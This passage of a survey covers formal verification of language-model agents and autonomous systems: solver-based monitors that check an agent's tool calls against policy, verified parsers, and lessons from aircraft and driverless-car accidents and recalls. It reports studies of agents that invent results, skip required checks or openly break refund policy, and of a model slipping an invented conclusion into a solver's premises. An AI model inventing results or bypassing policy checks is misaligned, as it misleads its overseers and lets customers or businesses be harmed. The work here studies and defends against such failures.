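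*SafePyramid* (2026), which tests whether models can apply written rules to conversations, suggests which mistakes models are likely to share. When the rules were independent, the main difficulty was connecting a rule to the evidence in the conversation. Models often matched keywords without checking the rule's scope, the speaker's attitude or who was speaking. When judging exceptions, they relied on one phrase that seemed to fit and missed the context that ruled the exception out. A refund agent could similarly treat the message "My husband would say yes, but I'm not sure" as the customer's agreement because it contains the word "yes". Another model that relies on keywords would probably fail on the same message.

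### Having people check the rules

Comparing translations cannot catch an error in the formal policy itself, so Bayless and colleagues had a person revise their formal version of the airline Ryanair's refund policy. They tested the tool on 62 statements. Without revision, it approved 11 of the 44 right answers and two of the 18 wrong ones. After several hours of revision, it approved 20 right answers and no wrong ones. With only 18 wrong answers in the test, however, a tool that approves 15% of wrong answers would still approve none of them about one time in twenty.

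The tool's reports helped to find the errors. For example, a customer asks about a refund after being denied boarding, and the chatbot correctly says that they qualify. The tool reported this situation as impossible because one rule refused refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while another granted them to anyone the airline had denied boarding. The model had formalised the general statement at the start of the document without the exceptions that came later.

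Other problems needed a decision from someone with authority over the policy. For example, the policy says that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but doesn't make clear whether this includes people who travelled anyway. Such a review also becomes harder as the document grows. The tool generated 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from 274 pages.

### Giving the model smaller questions

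A designer can ask a model for single facts rather than a whole translation, and leave all the reasoning to a solver. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to judge what AI agents have done.

In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. Code reads prices and dates from the structured records, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions about anything else. Another step writes the requirements in Dafny, and Z3 evaluates them. The total of $750 is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day too early, so the verdict is "unsafe".

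The design addresses a weakness in asking a model for an overall verdict. When Zhou and colleagues did this with neatly organised records, the model could get the individual facts right and still miss a condition such as "if flying". The table shows how often each method's verdict was correct, with ranges across seven agent models and Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

| Test collection | Model judges directly | FormalJudge |
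|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: harmful use of tools | 52.5–72.2% | 71.8–84.1% |
| VitaBench: errands with many constraints | 59.3–74.4% | 64.2–82.1% |
| Deceivers: agents that invent results | 60.8–71.3% | 89.6–96.9% |

The solver's step is deterministic, but FormalJudge was still wrong about 16% to 36% of the time on the first two collections. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the language model, which sometimes broke the user's request into the wrong requirements or extracted the wrong facts.

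"Correct" here means that a verdict matched the majority vote of three language models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. The labels are probably good enough to compare methods, but they can't measure errors the models have in common, because a misreading shared by all three would appear in the table as correct.

Splitting a question also helps only if the model answers the small question without assuming an answer to the large one. If a model can list "this customer is eligible for a refund" as a fact, the solver will prove that the customer is eligible. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a model putting an invented conclusion among the solver's premises, which the solver then "rediscovers". To prevent this, it uses a checked interface that compares the model's proposals with the source before anything reaches the solver. The guarantee then depends on the component that makes the comparison.

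Error messages from the solver don't solve the problem either. Many systems return them to the model and ask for another attempt, but a well-formed translation that misrepresents the text produces no error message, as *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) points out. The method in that paper also gives the model the smallest set of constraints it wrote that contradict one another. This would expose the clash between Ryanair's two rules, but not a wrong date that fits every rule.

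### Checking an agent's actions

An agent that can cancel bookings or send money should be checked before it acts. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) placed Z3 between a simulated airline agent and its tools. Before each call that the policy restricts, a language model extracts the relevant values from the conversation and the call, and Z3 checks whether they are compatible with the formal policy. If they aren't, the system blocks the call and tells the agent which rules conflict.

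The team ran 50 airline tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and GPT-4o extracting the values. Among the agent's calls that changed data, the share that were wrong fell from about half without the check to 29% with it, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall task success improved slightly.

The 29% seems to count every change that the benchmark didn't expect, which would include mistakes that break no rule, such as changing the wrong booking. Some violations also got through early versions because the formal rules were too loose, and Winston and colleagues don't separate these causes in the final result. The 29% is therefore not an extraction error rate. Sankar and colleagues found that no forbidden call got past their Lean monitor, but they used the monitor's own formal policy and evidence to decide what was forbidden, so their test would miss a call that was allowed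 because of a wrong fact.

The two systems also treat missing information differently. The system by Winston and colleagues allows a call if Z3 can find values for the remaining variables that satisfy the policy. If the rules need a booking date and nothing supplies one, the solver can pick any date that satisfies them. The system reduces this risk by listing the values that the model must fill in for each tool. The Lean monitor refuses a call when required data is missing.

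A designer can prove that missing data never makes a system less careful. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a study of medical rule sets, requires that marking a critical value as unknown never lower a patient's assigned urgency. The Z3 solver can check this for every combination of inputs because each input has a limited set of possible values. On 832 rule sets and requirements, Z3 found all 612 planted violations, while 1,000 random tests per case missed 43. If a model overlooks a patient's temperature and reports "unknown", a rule set that meets the requirement will assign at least as much urgency as it would have with the temperature, but the requirement gives no protection if the model reports a normal temperature for a feverish patient. The study does not verify free-text inputs.

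Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) explicitly acknowledge this gap in their own system in *VeriGuard*. A language model writes a policy function in Python, and a verifier proves that the function meets its formal conditions. When the agent acts, another language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's data, and the proof does not cover this step. The team used a model here because the data can be unstructured and fixed code would be less flexible.

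### Right results from unchecked facts

A wrong input causes no visible harm if the result happens to be right. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where an agent skipped a check the policy requires but still reached the correct result.

In one airline scenario, the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer writes that they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking time. The simulated customer is telling the truth, so the final database is correct and the benchmark counts the run as a success. In a clinic scenario, a customer claims to be a Gold member, and nearly all the agents calculate the discount without looking up the membership.

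To find such cases, the researchers replayed code that enforces the policy on the logs of finished conversations. Whenever this code looked something up, a search program checked the log for an earlier lookup by the agent that had supplied the same information. If there was none, the agent had acted on an unchecked fact. One author labelled about 400 conversations by hand to test the method. The search program matched the labels perfectly when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it, but about 60% of its alarms were false when GPT-5.1-Codex wrote it.

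The six agents skipped a required check and still got the right result in 8% to 17% of the runs in which they changed data, or 4% to 8.5% of all runs. They most often skipped checking whether a new flight was still available. In another 12% to 22% of runs, the agents openly broke the policy.

When simulated customers are honest, an agent that believes them usually gets the right result, so a benchmark that checks only results makes the agents' inputs look more reliable than they are. A customer who wants an undeserved refund will exploit such an agent.

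The fix is simple when the fact is in a database. The enforcement code that the researchers replayed can also run before each call and look up the booking time itself, so the customer's statement does not affect the decision, however the model interprets it.

### Parsers with a proof

Code can reliably look up a booking time because the database stores it in a defined format. Engineers can prove that a parser for such a format is correct for every possible input.

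Writing a separate proof for every parser would be slow. Verified parser generators avoid this by taking a description of a format and producing both the parser and its proof. EverParse, one of the best known, takes a list of fields, each with a size and optional conditions. For example, a refund message might have four bytes for the order number, one byte for the status, which must be between 0 and 3, and two bytes for the amount, which must be at most 500.

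EverParse translates this description into F\*, a programming language with built-in proof checking. F\* and Z3 then check the proof obligations, and if any fails, the tool produces no parser. Otherwise it translates the F\* code into C. According to the theorem, for every sequence of bytes, the C function accepts the message exactly when it is long enough and its fields meet the conditions. The function also never reads outside the message, its arithmetic never overflows, and it always finishes.

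A proof that covers every sequence of bytes also covers messages that an attacker designed to break the parser. The lean-zip archive parser had no such proof, and it used a size read from the file without checking it.

### Access rules as a message format

Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, use EverParse to decide who may do what. They start from a series of security holes in commercial gateways, where the rules were right but the code misread the requests. A Palo Alto Networks gateway treated a header as proof that the sender had logged in, although any sender could set that header. The OPNsense firewall checked whether a permitted address appeared anywhere in the requested one, so a user could reach the forbidden page for managing users by adding "?api/core/menu" to its address.

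Their system packs everything a decision needs into one 75-byte message. Four bytes describe the user's session, 64 bytes hold eight rules, and five bytes describe the request. The last two bytes carry no information, but the format attaches the access conditions to them. A message fits the format only if the user has not made too many requests and at least one rule matches. The parser therefore makes the access decision and accepts exactly the requests that the rules allow.

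Suppose one rule lets administrators read and change the page /api/policy, and another lets operators read it. When an operator tries to change the page, the first rule does not match because the operator's role is too low, and the second does not match because it covers only reading, so the parser rejects the message. Unused rule slots contain a reserved number that matches no request, so a system without any rules refuses every request.

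Because the rules are part of the message and the theorem covers all messages, an administrator can edit a rule without a new proof. EverParse generates about 4,000 lines of C from a 245-line description of the format.

The drawback is a very limited rule language. It has no wildcards, so an administrator can't write "everything under /api/firewall/". To apply it to OPNsense, the team had to replace 201 address patterns with 420 exact addresses. The proof for eight rules took 19 seconds, but for 32 rules the solver ran out of memory at 24 gigabytes. By splitting the rules into groups of eight, the team proved parsers with room for 512 rules in under 17 minutes, though the system they ran end to end had only eight.

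Web requests arrive as text of varying length, which EverParse can't handle directly. The team wrote a separate program to extract the address and the type of request, and proved it correct in F\*. It compares each address byte by byte with a fixed list. The system treats a different spelling of a listed address as unknown and refuses it. A proved parser can therefore take text as input, provided the text follows a written grammar.

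The proof does not cover the short piece of hand-written code that copies the values into the 75 bytes. A mistake there would corrupt the message before it reaches the parser. The component that logs users in is also unverified. If it mistakenly gives an operator the role of administrator, the parser correctly reads "administrator" and lets the operator change the page.

### Between defined formats and free text

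Customers' messages, like images, lack the format description or grammar that a parser proof needs. Engineers can label examples and count errors, as in the tests of Automated Reasoning checks and *CAPE*. They can also use the examples to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a target, as the translator of robot instructions does. Both kinds of result apply only to inputs like the examples. A customer who wants to cheat can try one message after another until the model misreads one, and a 1.4% error rate on ordinary text doesn't limit how often that succeeds. A theorem about a verified parser covers such attempts too, because it doesn't assume that inputs are typical.

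Where the boundary lies in a particular system is partly a design choice. A shop could obtain the inputs for its refund rule as follows:

| What the rule needs to know | Source | Evidence that the program reads it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Field in the shop's database | Proof |
| The customer's consent | Button that shows the exact refund | Proof |
| Amount requested | Number field in a form | Proof |
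| Whether the goods arrived broken | Customer's description or photo | Error rate on labelled examples |

The shop could replace the description with a box that the customer ticks if the goods arrived broken. A developer can prove that the program reads the box correctly, but the box records only the customer's claim and gives no evidence of whether the goods are broken. A more exact input can therefore be less informative. A shop that wants to catch false claims has to keep the photo and accept some misreadings.

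## Accidents and recalls in deployed systems

An aircraft or a driverless car has to rely on its sensors, whereas a shop can choose how its refund program gets its facts. Official investigations and recall filings document failures on real runways and streets, while the laboratory studies of cameras relied mostly on simulators and recorded images. Nobody had formally verified any of the systems involved end to end, so the cases show which errors would remain even if the decision rule were proved correct, but not how often verified systems fail.

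### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw during a thunderstorm, overran the runway and came to rest beyond an earth bank. Two people died.

Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 slows down with reverse thrust and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Both would be dangerous in flight, so software keeps them locked until the aircraft is on the ground. The designers had to define "on the ground" using quantities that sensors can measure. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers unlocked only when both main landing legs carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers or wheels on both sides were turning at the equivalent of 72 knots. Reverse thrust unlocked only with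 weight on both legs.

The crew expected a crosswind from the right and landed with the right wing low, a normal technique in such wind. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then the left leg carried no weight and its wheels were not turning, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked. The wheel brakes took about four more seconds to work, because they depended on the speed of the wheels. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* reprints the investigators' conclusion that by then too little runway was left for the aircraft to stop.

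Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, argues that judging whether such an effect matters requires numbers. A rough calculation suggests that this one did. The aircraft covered 755 m in the nine seconds, or about 84 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes an average deceleration of 2.8 m/s² in the 1,275 m left after the left wheels touched, compared with 1.7 m/s² in the 2,030 m left after the right wheels touched.

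The software followed its written conditions, but those conditions did not fit a landing on one leg. This is a failure of the intent premise, because people wanted the aircraft to brake once it had landed and the formal rule was narrower. However, the classification depends on where the verification boundary lies. If a proof had started from a value called "on_ground" and left out the sensor logic, the same event would be a failure of the input premise, because "on_ground" was false while the aircraft was rolling on its right wheels.

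A proved policy would not have changed the outcome, because the proof would have confirmed that the spoilers stay locked in this situation. A lower weight threshold would not have helped during the nine seconds either, because the left leg carried no weight. Another sensor, such as a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, could have shown that the aircraft was very low, but a radio altimeter also reads close to zero just before touchdown, when the spoilers must stay shut. The designers would have needed a different rule, such as one that allowed some braking when a single leg was firmly on the runway.

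Writing a braking rule in formal notation can reveal gaps in its description. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the crew manual's account of the braking systems into such a notation and found ambiguities and missing cases. This method checks the manual only against itself, so someone still has to think of conditions the rule might not handle, such as a landing with one wing low.

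The accident also had no single cause. The Commission attributed it to the crew's decisions after they heard of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. It added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that the operating manual gave too little information about longer landing distances.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 m.

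Cruise explained the manoeuvre in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. After a collision, the software pulls over or stays put depending on who else was involved, whether the impact was at the front or the side, and how severe it seemed. In this case it classified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over. That makes sense after a scrape along the side, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car.

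The input was wrong in this case because the structured state recorded a side impact. The rule for side impacts worked as designed, so a valid proof of that rule would not have changed the outcome.

"Side impact" is a category, not a number, so it can't be given an error margin in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is the set of possible states used in some shields. If that set had contained both "side impact" and "person under the car", staying put would have been the only action safe for the person, though this approach would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane. If the software had been confident of a side impact, the car would still have moved. A separate sensor that detects a body under the car would probably have prevented the dragging, if the rule had required a clear reading before any movement. Cruise chose a software update and stated that a car with the update would have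 stayed still.

The recall covers only what the car did after the impact, not whether a more careful car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

American recall forms have a field for the cause of the defect. The entry is "NR" in both NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the form for this recall, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, which concerns a Cruise car that hit a city bus in March 2023. Readers have to infer the cause from the manufacturer's description of the defect and the remedy.

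### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected cars.

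Two faults combined to cause the failure. When the software concluded that the car was blocking somebody, it was often wrong, which is an input failure. Its decision rule also ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped, and Waymo describes changing this ranking. The ranking had done no visible harm until the prediction software changed, much as CompCert's incomplete register lists were harmless until somebody added an optimisation.

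Trying to prove that a car stopped for a bus never sets off while the signals are active would have exposed this fault, provided engineers wrote the requirement without an exception for priority vehicles. The proof would have had to cover the case where the signals are active and the car is blocking a priority vehicle, and it would have failed there under the old ranking. With the exception, the proof would have succeeded, and the fault would have been in the intent premise instead. An independent sensor would have helped less, because the cars had already recognised that they should yield to the bus.

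A later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

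In this incident, a human assistant supplied part of the controller's input. A proved rule against passing a bus with active signals would have let the car go, because the value it received was "not active". Asking a person is a sensible way to get an independent reading, but how much it helps depends on how the rule combines the answers. Requiring both the assistant and the car's own cameras to find the signals off could only have made the car more cautious, and the downside would have been a short wait. Whether that would have kept this car stationary depends on how the software read the lights. The NTSB is still investigating and has not named a probable cause.

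### Recognising a hazard and responding to it

Several other Waymo recalls make it possible to separate errors in recognising a hazard from errors in responding to it, at least in part.

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. The company recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 (Carrier Management, 2024).

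NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the clearest example of a car responding wrongly to a hazard it had recognised. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car without passengers was on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but did not stop. While Waymo developed a permanent remedy, it kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

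In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 events in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In six, in Phoenix in April 2026, the cars did not recognise signs that closed the ramps. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, the cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo writes that in these seven the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear how many involved each error or both.

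In another crash, on 8 May 2026, a car stopped on the signal of an officer directing traffic, then moved forward into a collision after other traffic blocked its view of the officer, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, gives the same outline. The error resembles the one in the Verdi server, which treated a snapshot it could not open as one that did not exist. If the software loses the order when it loses sight of the officer, a rule requiring the car to obey every current order will let it move.

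The table gives a judgement on what would have changed each outcome. These are inferences from short accounts, and nobody has tested them.

| Case | Where the fault lay | A proved policy | A wider margin | An independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | World premise: wrong prediction of the pickup's motion | No | Yes, if the car had kept clear of every path the pickup could take | No, unless it recognised the tow |
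| Flooded road | Decision rule | Yes, if the requirement was to stop | Not needed | No, the car had detected the water |
| Closed ramps, Phoenix | Input premise | No | No, the cars did not recognise the signs | Yes, a list of planned closures |
| Closed lanes, Bay Area | Input premise, decision rule or both | Only where the ranking was at fault | Perhaps, by slowing at the first sign of roadworks | Perhaps, if the closure was on a list |
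| Officer out of sight | Input premise | No | Yes, if an order stood until the officer cancelled it | Only if it still had a view of the officer |

Waymo's remedy for the freeway cases includes most of these measures. The updated software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it *may* be in one. Separate operational changes help identify planned closures in advance.

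Where the fault lay in the flooded-road case depends on what the designers wanted. If they deliberately chose slowing down as the response on fast roads, where a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash, a proof would have confirmed that the car slows down, and the fault would have been in the intent premise. Waymo's filing does not establish whether they made that choice.

### Repeated incidents and missing rates

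On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of the school-bus recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. It had found that most of the incidents from its earlier investigation happened after Waymo finished the update. The review will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the review does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

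The update may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the investigation stayed open for almost a year after the update, so a lower rate could still have produced more incidents. The later incidents show that the update did not remove every cause. For example, it could not have prevented the mistaken answer from Michigan.

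The counts also measure different things. Waymo reported 12 citations linked to one software fault, while the Austin school district documented 19 violations regardless of cause and Atlanta's schools recorded six. NHTSA asked Waymo about a broader category, which included passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm. The regulator keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Even with the total, calculating a failure rate would require the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus.

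Recall filings list failures but rarely record how often the same software handled a closed lane or a flooded road correctly. They are therefore compatible with Waymo's statement that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports alongside the recalls.

Waymo listed 13 events in its first freeway recall and 11 in the second, in November. At least 15 of these 24 happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. The cars run the same software, so when one misjudges a closure, the next car to arrive is likely to misjudge it too. The two cars that hit the same pickup fit this pattern. A fleet of 4,000 cars is therefore a much weaker test than 4,000 independent drivers would be.

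The freeway problem also returned after a remedy. Waymo had updated every car by 29 June 2026, but its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by the three on 9 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November because the incursions had continued despite the corrections made after May. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles without a final remedy. It has said only that a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving there in unusual circumstances, so it is unclear whether the June update failed or the cars had met a new problem.

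## What reliability can be claimed

A failure rate for a whole car has to combine the proof about the car's policy with measurements of everything the proof does not cover. The proof alone does not give that rate, and neither do recall filings.

### A bound on the whole system

By the containment argument, a system fails only if at least one of four premises is false. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise fails:

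P(system fails) ≤ P(input) + P(world) + P(intent) + P(code)

All the terms must refer to the same period, such as one trip. The bound holds even if the premises do not fail independently. If two fail on the same trip, the sum counts that trip twice, which only makes the bound more conservative.

The figures in this example of a delivery van are invented. On any trip, the chance that the van's vision network errs by more than the proof allows is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the road behaves differently from the model is 1 in 10,000, as is the chance of a situation that the requirement does not fit. The chance that the code premise fails is 1 in a million. The van's failure rate is therefore at most the sum of these chances, 0.001201, or about 1 in 830 trips. Making the code premise certain would leave this bound at about 1 in 830, but halving the vision network's error rate would lower it to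 about 1 in 1,430. The true failure rate could be much lower than the bound, because many wrong readings do no harm.

By the same reasoning, there is a limit to how much a proof can improve a system already in use. Suppose a shop traces 100 failures of its refund agent and finds that 70 came from the policy, 20 from parsing and 10 from the specification. A proof of the policy can prevent at most those 70, leaving at least 30, so it can reduce failures by a factor of at most 100/30, or about 3.3. If only 20 of the 100 failures had come from the policy, the limit would be 1.25.

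The real gain can be smaller because some failures have two causes. A refund that a faulty policy wrongly approved may also have depended on a misread date, which correcting the policy does not fix. Once the proof is in place, two thirds of the remaining failures come from parsing, and further work on the policy prevents none of them.

Few teams have published a breakdown of this kind. The software audits described earlier counted bugs, not the failures that each bug caused.

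### How errors accumulate

A controller makes many decisions, and small error rates add up. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, give the basic formula. If each input causes a failure with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability of at least one error is 9.5% over 1,000 decisions and 63% over 10,000. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 of them on a ten-hour flight. To fail on at most one flight in a billion, it can fail on at most about 3 inputs in a million billion.

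The formula assumes that failures are independent. If errors occur at the same average rate but in bursts of ten, only about 1% of runs of 1,000 decisions contain any error, but each of those runs contains ten in a row. Multiplying n by p gives an upper limit on the probability that a run contains an error, whatever the pattern of errors. Here that limit is 10%.

If the theorem proved about a policy is true and its premises hold, the policy will never make a forbidden choice. Any doubt is about whether the program contains a fault at all, and that doubt does not grow with use. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives this as one reason for estimating a probability of perfection. Someone who is 99% sure that a program is free of faults can claim at least a 99% chance that it will never fail. By contrast, a program with a measured failure rate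 of 1 in 10,000 per decision will almost certainly fail within 100,000 decisions.

### What failure-free testing can show

Testing can bound the error rate of parts that a proof does not cover. Suppose a parser reads n randomly chosen inputs without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 inputs, that bound is about 1 in 1,000.

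This is enough for many purposes, but not for the failure rates that aviation requires. To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours without failing, or about 340,000 years. If all 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall drove day and night, they would take 76 years to cover that many hours. Butler and Finelli use a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculate that at this rate a single system would run on average for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and that 10,000 copies running together would run on average for 114 years before one failed.

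Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another t clean hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a 50% chance of running 1,000 more without failure and a 10% chance of running 9,000 more. For even odds of a billion more failure-free hours, an observer must either watch a billion first or have strong confidence in the program before the test begins.

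That belief could come from a good record with earlier products, but such records are short. If ten earlier controllers built by the same method all reached their target, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same. The formula assumes that the new controller resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are.

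A proof could justify a stronger belief, but Littlewood and Strigini see two obstacles: errors in the proof and differences between the formal description and the real world. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs, but not to remove the mismatch with the world. They add that finding an error in a proof gives no information about how often the program fails. For example, the libcrux proofs were faulty, but the code they described was correct.

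All these calculations assume that test conditions resemble those in later use. Testing a network on thousands of daytime images does not bound its error rate at night, as the results for the taxiing aircraft showed.

### Giving a proof a number

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to include a proof in a reliability calculation. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and simple enough that it might contain no design fault.

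If both systems were complex, multiplying their failure rates would be a mistake. Some demands are harder than others, so when one system fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and the other system is more likely to fail too. Experiments have confirmed that separately written programs do not fail independently.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by describing the two systems, which they call channels, with different kinds of probability. Channel A, the complex one, fails on a random demand with probability p_A. Channel B, the simple one, contains a fault with probability p_B. If B has no fault, the system never fails. If B has a fault, they assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is then at most

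p_A × p_B.

This multiplication is valid because B either has a fault or does not before the demand arrives. If the two probabilities are known, A's failure on a particular demand therefore gives no information about whether B has a fault.

In practice assessors have to estimate both, and their doubts may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the reactor, which would affect B as well. Littlewood and Rushby collect all such shared doubts in a separate term, C, and assume that the system fails whenever a shared fault exists. The bound becomes approximately

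C + p_A × p_B.

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, so the result is 2 in 100,000. Adding a second channel that is only 99% likely to be perfect reduces the failure rate fifty-fold.

A formal proof is evidence that p_B is small, but it does not calculate p_B, so the estimate remains a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for software, but admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. The total also cannot fall below the shared term. If both p_A and p_B fell to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 1 in 100,000. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of the same size for claims about common causes.

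In this argument, "perfect" means that B never fails at what the system really has to do, so a valid proof of a wrong specification does not make B perfect. If B fails once in testing, the claim is lost and B has to be replaced completely. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the idea in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Their "quasi-perfect" channel has a failure rate so small that it makes no practical difference, a description that suits a proved program with an extremely rare compiler fault.

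For a monitor that watches another component, Littlewood and Rushby use the same formula with an added term for shared parts such as sensors. Suppose a refund agent proposes a forbidden refund in 1 of 100 requests, and its proved monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault. The product is 1 in 100,000. If the agent and the monitor also rely on the same record of whether the goods arrived broken, and that record wrongly permits a refund in 1 of 200 requests, the bound is 0.005 + 0.00001. The system can still fail about once in 200 requests, even though the monitor stops nearly all of the agent's own mistakes.

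In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of the pumps could not send its commands. A separate device detected that fuel was low, but the warning system ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer is healthy.

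A monitor can also do harm when it works exactly as specified. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible and therefore as a sign of a broken data connection. The aircraft had stalled and was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored property and the real event varies from case to case, so assessors have to measure how reliable it is and cannot call it perfect.

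Of the systems described earlier, the proved monitors for the highway car and the refund agent could serve as channel B, since each applies a short rule. A vision network could not, because it makes errors at a known and fairly high rate.

### A proved driving rule and measured sensing

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, has proposed dividing the safety argument for a whole car in this way. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They estimate that human driving causes one death per million hours and assume that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety by driving would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. A change to the planning software would require driving the whole distance again, because other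 drivers react to what the car does.

One approach is to prove the planner safe and measure only the sensing. Sensing errors depend much less on the car's own actions than planning errors do, so engineers can test new software on recorded drives.

Each rule in RSS has two parts, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a study of the model's logical foundations. One is a condition that the car can check now, from present speeds and positions. The other is a "proper response" that keeps the car safe as long as the condition held when the response began. For a car following another, the condition is a minimum gap:

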